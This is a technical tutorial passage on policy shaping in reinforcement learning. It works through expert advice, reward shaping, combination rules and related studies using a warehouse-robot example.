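# Policy shaping: combining expert heuristics with what a reinforcement learning agent has learned

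## What an advisor is and where advice can enter a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward. It needs no worked examples of correct behaviour, but it may need a very large number of trials, because an agent that starts with no knowledge can do little better than act at random until it receives some reward. People who know the task can often shorten the search with a rule of thumb. An *advisor* is such a rule, supplied from outside the learning process as a function that takes the agent's current situation and returns a preference among the available actions. *Policy shaping* uses those preferences to change the agent's action probabilities directly, without turning the preferences into reward. Good advice can speed up learning considerably, but poor advice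 can make the agent behave worse than it would have alone.

### A warehouse robot and the basic terms

A robot carrying bins through a warehouse can turn left, go straight or turn right at each junction. Its designer knows the rule "go straight in a clear aisle", which usually works but fails when the bin belongs in a side aisle.

The *state* is the information the robot uses to choose its next move: its position, its destination, and whether the aisle ahead is clear. An *action* is one of the three moves. Each action takes the robot to a new state and brings a *reward*, which is a number. Here the designer gives 10 points for a delivery, which ends the trip, and nothing for any other step. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from the present on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.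 With γ = 0.9, a delivery three steps ahead adds 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29 points, to the return. States, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks.

A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot forms its *learned policy*, π_L, from the rewards it receives. The *advice policy*, π_E, expresses the advisor's preferences as probabilities.

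Many agents derive the learned policy from values. The value Q(s,a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A common way to get from values to probabilities is the *softmax*:

π_L(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

Values of 1 for left, 2 for straight and 0 for right give probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. A new robot whose values all equal zero makes each move one time in three, whether the aisle is clear or not. Since the softmax never gives an action zero probability, the robot keeps trying moves that currently look worse, which is called *exploration*. The robot needs exploration because it cannot learn the value of a move it never makes, but exploration is also why learning is slow.

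After each step the agent corrects its estimate. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the correction is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. A close relative called SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it values straight at 5 and left at 2, and turns left in order to explore. Q-learning puts 5 into the correction; SARSA puts in 2. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it estimates the value of the best behaviour even while the agent behaves differently. SARSA is *on-policy*: it estimates the value of the behaviour that the agent really follows, exploratory turns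 included. The difference matters once an advisor influences the choice of action, because the robot's behaviour then comes only partly from its learned policy.

Some agents do not use Q. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises expected return. Actor-critic methods pair such a policy (the actor) with an estimate of how good each state is (the critic).

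### The four entry points

A learning agent estimates values from rewards, derives a policy from those values, and uses the policy to make decisions. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) sort methods by the stage at which advice enters this process.

- **Reward.** The designer pays the robot a bonus of, say, half a point each time it goes straight in a clear aisle.
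- **Value.** The designer raises the robot's estimate of Q for going straight in a clear aisle, and learning continues from the raised figure.
- **Policy.** The robot merges the advisor's probabilities with its own, so that it becomes more likely to go straight in a clear aisle.
- **Decision.** The robot's policy stays as it is, but at a clear aisle an instruction removes left and right from the moves it may make.

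Policy shaping differs only slightly from biasing individual decisions. Najar and Chetouani count a method as policy shaping if it alters the policy itself or keeps a lasting model of the teacher to consult at each choice. They call it "decision biasing" if it simply applies an instruction and keeps no record. An advisor in the form of a function is already a lasting model, so methods that use one mostly count as policy shaping. The broader definition of policy shaping given above covers both categories.

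The survey also separates general advice, which someone writes down before learning starts, from contextual advice, which a teacher gives as the agent works ("good", "turn left"). The warehouse rule is general advice. Nobody has to watch the robot, and the designer decides exactly which features of the situation trigger the rule. But the designer must understand the task, the building and the robot's sensors well enough to anticipate the cases the rule should cover. Much of the evidence on combining advice with learning comes from live feedback instead. Najar and Chetouani argue that the same methods should work for both kinds of advice, though they note that researchers have tested some of them on only one.

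### What can go wrong with a bonus reward

Adding a bonus to the reward is the traditional method, and it has worked in many domains. Its main danger is that it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the warehouse has a clear aisle that loops back on itself. With the half-point bonus and γ = 0.9, driving round the loop for ever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5 points. A delivery ten steps ahead, on a route with no clear aisles, is worth only 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 points, so a robot that maximises its return will never deliver the bin.

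*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in an agent that was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner, and its only real reward was in the bottom right corner. It also received one extra point for every move right or down, so it could keep earning points by stepping right and then left until time ran out. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, its performance got worse with practice. A plain bonus did less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, since an endless cycle does no harm there.

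The designer must also decide how many points the advice is worth, which the rule doesn't specify. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tried bonuses of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points for the "right" and "wrong" labels of a simulated teacher. The best size was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

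F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, Φ might rise as the bin gets closer to its destination. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind of added reward may change it without further assumptions about the task.

The proof rests on a cancellation. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of its bonuses is

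[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot cannot affect that number, since it depends only on where the robot starts. In *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) express the same result in terms of values, stating that the bonus lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

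This guarantee covers the end result of learning but not how long learning takes. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based bonuses makes exactly the same updates as a learner that gets no bonuses but starts with Φ(s) added to its values, provided both have the same experiences. A bad potential is therefore as harmful as a bad starting estimate. In tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, values that start too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Such advice also has no effect on the robot's first move, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the starting values of left, straight and right, and the softmax depends only on differences between values.

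A potential defined on states can express "closer to the destination is better", but it is hard to use for a rule about actions, such as "go straight in a clear aisle". Later work extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the advice can still cancel out. Suppose the designer sets Φ = 1 for going straight in each of two clear aisles, and one aisle leads into the other. Ignoring discounting, a robot that goes straight through both receives 1 − 1 = 0 on the way from the first to the second, so it gets no bonus for following the advice there. Their remedy is to let the agent learn a second value function from the negative of the intended bonus and to use its current estimates as the potential. Once those estimates have settled, the agent receives the intended bonus on average, and the best policy stays the same. On the grid where the plain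 bonus had failed, an agent using this method learned much faster than one without advice. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful applications in robotics have used simple direct bonuses, which carry no such guarantee.

### Advice before the action or after it

A rule given as a bonus also has no effect on what the robot does until the robot has gone straight in a clear aisle by chance, collected the half point and updated its estimate. If it stores a separate value for each position, it has to repeat this in every aisle. Advice that enters at the policy or the decision can affect the first move.

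Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, compared the two kinds of advice on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between hills to reach the top of one. The agent had to learn a harder version of the task with an extra dimension, and its advisor was a policy from the ordinary version. In one condition, the agent received the advice as reward, through the second value function just described. In the other, it followed the advisor with a probability that started at 1 and shrank by one per cent after each attempt.

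When the old policy was close to optimal, following it directly gave good results at once, but performance then fell for a while before it recovered. Advice through reward took some experience to show any benefit and then brought steadier improvement. When the old policy came from only 25 attempts and was still poor, following it directly left the agent worse off than no advice, whereas advice through reward still helped. The comparison probably favors advice through reward somewhat, since an agent following the old policy directly had to pick at random how to translate its moves into the extra dimension. Even so, it suggests that when advice takes effect immediately, any harm it does is immediate too.

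Raising the stored values has a different weakness. Because of discounting, Q(s,a) reflects how far away the goal is, but advice about the next move doesn't include that distance. Najar and Chetouani warn that adding such advice to the values may stop learning from converging properly. They judge that policy shaping has performed better overall than the alternatives.

### Origins

The idea of a program that takes advice goes back to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, brought it to Q-learning. An observer wrote suggestions in a simple programming language, the system inserted them into the neural network that estimated the agent's values, and further learning refined them. Good advice raised the expected reward at any stage of training. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP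 Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, then used the Mountain Car task to test eight ways of combining reward with a model of a human trainer's approval and disapproval. The best total reward over 500 attempts came from adding the model's predictions to the agent's values only when the agent chose an action, with a weight that shrank by two per cent after each attempt. The potential-based version had the least influence of the eight, perhaps because the trainers' feedback compared actions and contained little information about which states were good. The study covered one task and one learning algorithm, with models from two trainers, but it turned attention towards action selection. Griffith and colleagues introduced the name "policy shaping" in 2013 for an algorithm that treats "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions and infers a policy from them. The name stuck, although a reviewer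 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found it "a bit misleading" because the teacher comments on single actions and never on a whole policy.

### The decisions a designer has to make

Someone who wants to give the warehouse robot its rule by policy shaping has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. How to write the rule as a probability for each action, including the actions it does not favour.
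2. How to merge the advice policy with the learned policy into the *combined policy* from which the robot draws its moves: by averaging, by multiplying, or by adding a bonus to the values at the moment of choice.
3. How large to make the *advice weight*, the number that sets how strongly the advisor counts, given how often the advisor is wrong.
4. What to do if the robot's actions are continuous commands, such as a speed or a steering angle, and the advisor is a hand-built controller.
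5. How to update the agent correctly from actions that the advisor influenced.
6. When, and how fast, to reduce the advice weight to zero.
7. Whether to use a language model as the advisor.
8. Whether to add advice to an agent that has already finished training.
9. How to test whether the advice sped up learning, and whether it left an *advice bias*, a lasting difference between what the robot does and the best it could do.

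## Writing an expert's rule as probabilities over actions

The designer of the warehouse robot starts with a sentence, "go straight in a clear aisle", and needs a function that returns one number for each move in every state. Writing that function takes four steps:

1. State the condition in terms of what the robot can sense. "Clear" might become "the range finder detects nothing within three metres".
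2. Name the action that the rule prefers, or rank the actions.
3. Choose how strong the preference is.
4. Decide what the function returns in the states where the condition does not hold.

The third step is easiest with ratios. Suppose the designer thinks that in a clear aisle, straight is the best move eight times in ten, and left and right are each best one time in ten. The weights are then (1, 8, 1), in the order left, straight, right, and dividing by their sum gives the advice policy (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If a teacher has labelled some of the robot's moves as right or wrong, the designer can replace the guess with an estimate from those labels. A ranking can also be turned into weights. If each move gets twice the weight of the one ranked below it, "straight, then left, then right" gives the weights (2, 4, 1), or probabilities of about 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14.

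The effect of these numbers depends on how the robot combines them with its learned policy. The *product rule* multiplies the two probabilities of each action and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The *mixture rule* takes a weighted average, (1−w)π_L + wπ_E, where w is the advice weight. Under the product rule only the ratios matter, so the function can return (1, 8, 1) without normalizing it. Suppose the robot has learned that one bin belongs in an aisle to the left, so π_L = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) at that junction. Under this rule, the advice raises the probability of going straight from 0.05 to about 0.30, but left remains the most likely move at 0.67.

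### Neutral advice

When the aisle ahead is blocked, the rule gives no guidance, and the function should leave the learned policy alone. Under the product rule, a vector of ones does this:

π_L(a) × 1 / Σ_b [π_L(b) × 1] = π_L(a)

The sum equals one because the learned probabilities add up to one. Any other constant would also cancel. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) uses the uniform distribution when no advice is available, which has the same effect.

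When the expert's rule doesn't apply, uniform advice in a mixture still pulls the robot's policy toward equal probabilities. If π_L = (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) and w = 0.5, averaging with one third for each move gives about (0.29, 0.50, 0.21), so the robot turns right more than twice as often as its own experience suggests. A vector of ones doesn't fix this, since it isn't a probability distribution. The only neutral setting is w = 0 in that state, so an advisor for a mixture has to return a weight along with its probabilities.

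### Directives and soft advice

A *directive* gives one action a probability of one and every other action zero. *Soft advice* gives every action a nonzero probability, so the learned policy can still override the advice.

Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, used directives to guide a simulated robot that had to find and dock at a charging station on a table. The robot earned 100 points for docking and lost 50 for falling off the table. One directive made it turn whenever it faced an edge and was too close to it. A second made it keep turning when it was near the station but at the wrong angle. In all other situations, the advisor returned a one for every action. The advised robot learned faster than an unadvised one, which made slow progress. The experiment does not show how much each directive contributed.

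Those directives were safe because turning was right wherever they applied. A wrong directive does damage that learning can't undo. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent can either take one point or move to a second state, where one action earns ten points and the other loses ten. If a directive forces the losing action there, the agent can never earn the ten points, and its best plan is to avoid the second state and take the one point.

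Wrong soft advice, if strong enough, can also keep causing errors after the agent has learned which action is better. Plisnier and colleagues consider an advisor that assigns probability 0.01 to a good action and 0.99 to a bad one. If the agent has learned to choose the good action with probability 0.999, the product rule multiplies learned odds of 999 to 1 by advice odds of 1 to 99, and the agent still takes the bad action about 9 per cent of the time. This error rate approaches zero only as the learned probability of the good action approaches 1.

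Many zeros in advice are unintentional. A designer who writes "go straight in a clear aisle" as (0, 1, 0) may mean "usually". Under the product rule, the robot can then never turn out of a clear aisle, so it can never deliver a bin that belongs in a side aisle. It also can't learn that the turn is useful, because it never tries it. A mixture with w below one keeps the turn possible if the learned policy gives it some probability, because the learned policy keeps a share of 1 − w.

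People who give instructions live may still prefer directives. Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, report that an agent that follows advice only with some probability frustrates its teachers because it seems to disregard them, whereas their agent always obeys. No teacher watches each move when a rule is written in advance, so the designer can choose soft advice based on how well it works.

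### Softening by adding one

The designer can turn a directive into soft advice by adding one to every entry. With four actions, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 1, 1, 1), or (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) after rescaling. Under the product rule, this doubles the advised action's odds against any other action. The odds can never more than double, because every entry of an advice policy lies between zero and one before the addition. If an agent has learned to give the advised action a probability of 0.1 and some better action 0.7, the combined probabilities are about 0.18 and 0.64.

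Doubling the odds of the advised action can still make a large difference early on. An untrained agent picks that action 40 per cent of the time instead of 25, which makes ten advised moves in a row about 110 times as likely. A designer who wants stronger advice can add a smaller number to the directive. Adding c multiplies the odds by (1 + c)/c, so adding 0.1 multiplies them by 11 and adding 0.01 multiplies them by 101. For a mixture, the designer must rescale the softened vector before averaging.

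Plisnier and colleagues used the "add one" version to transfer a policy from one building to another. They trained an agent to cross a five-room grid of 20 by 18 cells until its policy was almost deterministic. They then moved two of the doors and used a softened version of the old policy to advise a new agent. The new agent learned much faster than an unadvised one, while an agent that continued from the old policy had great difficulty adjusting. They did not test an unsoftened advisor, so they did not measure how much the softening contributed.

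### Conditions that are uncertain or vague

If a camera reports a 70 per cent chance that an aisle is clear, rounding this up to "clear" discards the uncertainty. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep it by writing safety rules in a probabilistic programming language. In their example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The program multiplies the learned probability of each action by that action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the product rule, with the probability of safety as the advice. For the warehouse robot, the designer can similarly average the weight of 8 for a clear aisle and the neutral weight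 of 1 for a blocked one, using the camera's probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a shield that rounds each sensor reading to zero or one and rejects any action it classifies as unsafe. Across three games, with sensors more than 99 per cent accurate, their agents broke the safety rules 24.5 per cent less often. They attribute this to the rounding, but most of the gap must have another cause, because it was 25.7 per cent with perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round. Their method also penalises unsafe policies during training, and the other shield does not.

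The terms in a rule can also be vague. Even with a perfect camera, an aisle with one box at its edge is neither clear nor blocked. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes strict true-or-false rules as a poor fit for such knowledge and recommends fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The box might make "the aisle is clear" 0.6 true, so the rule would apply less strongly. *KoGuN* (2020) combines fuzzy rules written by people with a trainable module that adjusts them, and reports significantly faster learning even when the original rules performed very poorly. Because the module can correct the rules, this result is weaker evidence about an advisor that stays fixed.

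### Stating uncertainty separately from preference

A probability of 0.5 can mean "the evidence is evenly balanced" or "I have no idea". Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with *subjective logic*, an extension of probability that describes an opinion about a statement by four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Belief (b)** is the support for the statement.
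- **Disbelief (d)** is the support for its negation.
- **Uncertainty (u)** is the share left uncommitted for lack of knowledge, so that b + d + u = 1.
- **Base rate (a)** is the probability of the statement before any evidence. With four possible moves, it is 0.25.

The opinion converts to a probability by P = b + a × u. As uncertainty grows, the probability moves towards the base rate.

One example is Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. An advisor rates cells from −2 (bad) to +2 (good), and a separate calculation sets the uncertainty u, for instance from the distance between the advisor and the cell. The rating divides the remaining 1 − u between belief b and disbelief d. A rating of −2 puts all of it on disbelief, 0 splits it evenly, and +1 puts three quarters on belief. A hole rated −2 with u = 0.5 therefore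 has b = 0, d = 0.5 and a probability of 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

These ratings are for cells, but a policy assigns probabilities to moves, so the method applies each rating to every move that leads into the rated cell. For example, a bad rating for a hole counts against moving down from the cell above it and moving right from the cell to its left.

The next step is to fuse the opinion with the learned policy. Dagenais and David treat a learned probability p as an opinion with belief p, disbelief 1 − p and no uncertainty. They then use a fusion formula that discards the conflict between the two opinions and rescales what is left. For a learned probability, the formula simplifies to

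p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

An untrained agent next to the hole moves into it with probability p = 0.25, so p′ = 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.75), or about 0.143. The other three moves still have 0.25 each. Rescaling all four to sum to one gives 0.16 for the move into the hole and 0.28 for each of the others.

The simplified formula multiplies the odds of taking the move, p/(1 − p), by (1 − d)/(1 − b). Complete uncertainty gives a factor of one, which is neutral advice, and complete disbelief gives zero, which rules the move out permanently. The base rate has no effect. Any opinion with equal belief and disbelief also gives a factor of one, so "evenly balanced" and "no idea" have the same effect on the agent. With this fusion formula, subjective logic helps an expert choose the strength of the advice, but the agent receives only a single multiplier for each move.

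### Two tests on a frozen lake

Dagenais and David tested the method on a 12-by-12 lake with holes in a fifth of its cells. The agent earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its total over 10,000 attempts is the number of times it succeeded. They applied the advice once, before the first attempt, and the agent then learned as usual. Some of the advice came from a program that knew the map and rated either every cell or only the holes and the goal. Some came from a person who rated 10 or 5 per cent of the cells. They set u to the same value for all the advice in a run and averaged 30 runs per condition.

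Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, repeated the test. They aimed to help software engineers find long sequences of edits to their design models, but they again used a 12-by-12 frozen lake as the trial task, writing each move as an edit to a model of the lake. One of the two researchers acted as the human advisor. The table gives the average number of successes. Without advice, the agent averaged 607 in the first study and 698 in the second.

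| Uncertainty | All cells, 2024 | Holes and goal, 2024 | Person, 10% of cells, 2024 | All cells, 2025 | Holes and goal, 2025 | Person, 10% of cells, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 |
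| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 |

A little advice helped a lot. When one person rated only 5 per cent of the cells, with no uncertainty, the agent's total successes rose to 7,576 in the first study and 8,051 in the second. The first study also combined advice from two people, one at the start and one at the goal, whose uncertainty grew with distance. When each rated 10 per cent of the cells, the agent succeeded 7,552 times.

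At zero uncertainty, a disbelief of one removes every move into a rated hole. With all the holes rated, the agent could hardly fail except by wandering, so the zero-uncertainty scores show the effect of correct directives more than of soft advice. Weak advice may not help at all, since the score of 524 in the second study is below the unadvised score.

The 2025 paper reports that the gains were statistically significant up to u = 0.4 but not at 0.6 or above. That is hard to reconcile with the 5,094 successes at u = 0.6. With 30 runs per condition and no score above 10,000, a lead that large over 698 should pass the paper's significance test, however much the runs varied.

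Neither study tested whether stating uncertainty limits the harm when an expert is confident but wrong. It should, and that is the practical reason for doing it. The advisors in these experiments knew the map, so a higher u only weakened advice that was mostly correct, and performance fell.

### Common faults

A rule can be correct and still fail because its condition leaves out something important. In the car-racing game used by Yang and colleagues, the rejecting shield had perfect sensors for the grass beside the track but ignored the car's momentum. It led to 18 per cent more violations than using no shield. Their own softer shield had the same sensors and cut violations by half.

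Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, studied a similar failure in a simulated city. Their rule treated a move as unsafe if the next cell held a pedestrian, and stopping as always safe. But in one version of the city, the simulator replaced the car's chosen move with its previous one 30 per cent of the time, so a car that tried to stop could still hit someone. The researchers then had the agent choose whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and weighted each one by a learned estimate of the probability that it would finish safely. Violations fell by 75 per cent compared with the one-step rule, and by 98 per cent when the agent had learned the estimates beforehand.

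Making the rule itself look further ahead greatly increases the time needed to evaluate it. When Yang and colleagues extended their rule for a Pac-Man-like game from one step to three, violations fell by about 30 per cent, but evaluation time rose from 0.01 seconds to 0.66. At four steps, it rose to 27 seconds.

Expert knowledge often covers only some of the states an agent will meet. Where no rule applies, the function should return ones rather than zeros, because zeros make the product rule divide by zero when it rescales. Multiplying two directives that demand different actions in the same state causes the same error, so the designer should decide in advance which directive takes priority.

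Another way to fill gaps in the advice is to apply each instruction to later steps as well. When a person says "go right", the agent built by Krening and Feigh keeps going right for a set number of steps and stores the instruction for each state it passes through. A newer instruction replaces an older one, and where the agent has no advice, it acts on what it has learned. It learned faster, and from less instruction, than an agent using Griffith and colleagues' policy-shaping algorithm. The method suits tasks in which the right action rarely changes from one step to the next, but a warehouse robot using it could keep following an instruction past the junction where it needed to turn.

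**Advice about states.** Experts often describe places or situations ("keep out of the loading bay"), but the agent needs advice about moves. To use the frozen lake translation, the designer has to know where each move leads and, if a move has several possible outcomes, weight the advice about each outcome by its probability. The translated advice affects only the moves that enter a rated state, so a robot two junctions from the loading bay gets no warning, and one that far from the goal gets no guidance toward it. To guide the robot from further away, the designer has to rate the cells along the route as well, or use a potential, which applies to states directly.

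## Choosing the combination rule: averaging, multiplying or adding to values

At each junction, the warehouse robot has two sets of probabilities for its next move, but it needs a single set to sample from. Suppose the aisle ahead is clear. The robot's experience gives π_L = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for left, straight and right, and the designer's rule gives π_E = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

The mixture rule, (1 − w)π_L + wπ_E, averages the two. The product rule multiplies them, and an exponent β on the advice can serve as its weight:

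π(a) = π_L(a)π_E(a)^β / Σ_b π_L(b)π_E(b)^β

With β = 0 the robot ignores the advice, and with β = 1 this is the plain product of the previous section.

*Value addition* works on the values behind the learned policy. At the moment of choice the robot adds a bonus B(a) to each value Q(a), then chooses in its usual way, here with a softmax:

π(a) = exp([Q(a) + B(a)]/τ) / Σ_b exp([Q(b) + B(b)]/τ)

Here τ is the *temperature*, which was 1 in the softmax given earlier. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, and a lower one concentrates it on the action with the highest value. The stored values do not change. In the example, values of about (1.61, 1.39, 0) at τ = 1 produce the learned policy.

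| Policy | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Advice alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product, β = 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Product, β = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Value addition, bonus of 1 for straight | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

An average always lies between its two inputs, so no mixture can raise the probability of going straight above 0.80. The normalized product raises it to 0.84 because multiplication reinforces agreement between the sources. Both sources give turning right a probability of 0.10, which the product lowers to 0.03.

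### Multiplying probabilities is adding to values

The last two rows of the table are close because, for a softmax agent, the product rule and value addition are the same operation in different units. A softmax policy is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), and π_E(a)^β equals exp(β log π_E(a)). Multiplying them gives

π_L(a)π_E(a)^β ∝ exp([Q(a) + τβ log π_E(a)]/τ)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The right-hand side is a softmax over values that carry a bonus of τβ log π_E(a). At the junction, with τ = β = 1, the bonuses are −2.30 for left and right and −0.22 for straight. Only differences matter to a softmax, so this is a bonus of 2.08 for going straight. The bonus of 1 in the table therefore corresponds to β = 0.48.

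The two rules match at only one temperature. Designers often lower τ during training so that the robot explores less, and the rules then give different results. Suppose the robot has correctly learned that left is worth 5 points and straight 3, and ignore right. At τ = 1, its learned values favour left by e², or 7.4 to 1, while the advice favours straight by 8 to 1, so under the product rule it goes straight 52 per cent of the time. More training won't change that, since the values are already right. Lowering τ to 0.5 cuts the figure to 13 per cent, and lowering it to 0.25 cuts it to 0.3 per cent. With a fixed bonus of 2.08, straight is instead worth 5.08, just above left, so lowering τ makes the robot choose straight, the wrong move, more often.

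The effect of a fixed bonus also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a delivery earns 1,000 points instead of 10, every value grows a hundredfold. The designer can raise τ a hundredfold to keep the learned policy the same, but a bonus of 1 then changes the odds by only one per cent. The product and the mixture use only probabilities, so they need no adjustment.

### The product as a best compromise

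The product rule with β = 1 is also the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the robot wants a high value but pays a penalty for departing from the advice. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of one set of probabilities, p, from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. At the junction, the learned policy has a divergence of 0.53 from the advice, and the product has only 0.04. The robot looks for the p that maximises

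Σ_a p(a)Q(a) − τ KL(p‖π_E)

The answer is p*(a) = π_E(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. *DPDP* (2026), a paper on planning from recorded data, contains a short proof of the general result. Taking the logarithm of p* and rearranging gives Q(a) = τ[log p*(a) − log π_E(a) + log Z]. Put this into the objective, and the terms in log π_E cancel:

Σ_a p(a)Q(a) − τ KL(p‖π_E) = τ log Z − τ KL(p‖p*)

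Since Z does not depend on p, the robot maximizes the objective by choosing p = p*, which makes the last divergence zero. With the junction's numbers and τ = 1, the objective is 0.83 for the learned policy, 1.16 for the equal mixture, 1.27 for the advice alone and 1.34 for the product. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

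With an exponent β between 0 and 1, the same scheme applies a share β of the penalty to departure from the advice and the remaining 1 − β to departure from choosing at random. If the advice is uniform, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), this type of objective underlies both maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models.

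The proof shows that the product is the best compromise between earning reward and following the advice, not that it earns the most reward. If the advice is wrong, the best compromise is partly wrong too. The proof also covers only a single step and takes Q as given. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the optimal policy keeps this form at every step of a longer task, but there the values include the penalties the agent will incur later. A robot that learns Q from deliveries alone leaves out those penalties, so multiplying at each junction gives the best compromise for that junction but not necessarily for the whole trip.

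### When multiplying counts the evidence correctly

Griffith and colleagues give a different reason for multiplying, which is that the product is the Bayes-optimal way to combine *conditionally independent* sources. Two sources are conditionally independent if, once the best move is known, the errors of one carry no information about the errors of the other. Let D be the robot's experience and E the evidence behind the designer's rule. Bayes' rule then gives

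P(a is best | D, E) ∝ P(a is best | D) × P(a is best | E) / P(a is best)

The divisor is the prior, the probability that the move is best before anyone looks at either source. If all three moves start out equally likely, the divisor has no effect and the formula is the product rule. Otherwise the plain product counts the prior twice. Suppose straight is the best move at 60 per cent of all junctions, and neither the robot nor the designer knows anything more about the current one. Both report (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the product is (0.09, 0.82, 0.09), which raises the probability of straight without any new evidence. Dividing by the prior restores 0.6. The technical note *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011) shows how to separate out the prior in this way and replace it.

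The formula also requires each number to be the probability that an action is best, which a softmax over values does not supply. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution for each action's value. The agent repeatedly draws one sample from every distribution, and an action's probability in the learned policy is the share of rounds in which its sample is highest. These estimates were imperfect because the learner became confident too quickly, so the researchers compensated by tuning an exploration setting by hand.

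Sources that aren't independent are a more common problem than a bad prior. If the designer asks two colleagues for advice and both learned the same rule from the same manual, multiplying by (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) a second time raises the probability of going straight from 0.84 to 0.98, with no new evidence. The same thing happens if the designer builds the rule into the robot's starting values and also supplies it as advice. Dagenais and David's fusion formula accepts any number of advisors in any order, but it too multiplies the odds twice when given two copies of one opinion.

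If the designer knows about the overlap, exponents correct it. Giving each of the two colleagues β = 0.5 restores 0.84. When the overlap is between the advisor and the agent itself, theory suggests *geometric pooling*, in which the exponents add up to one:

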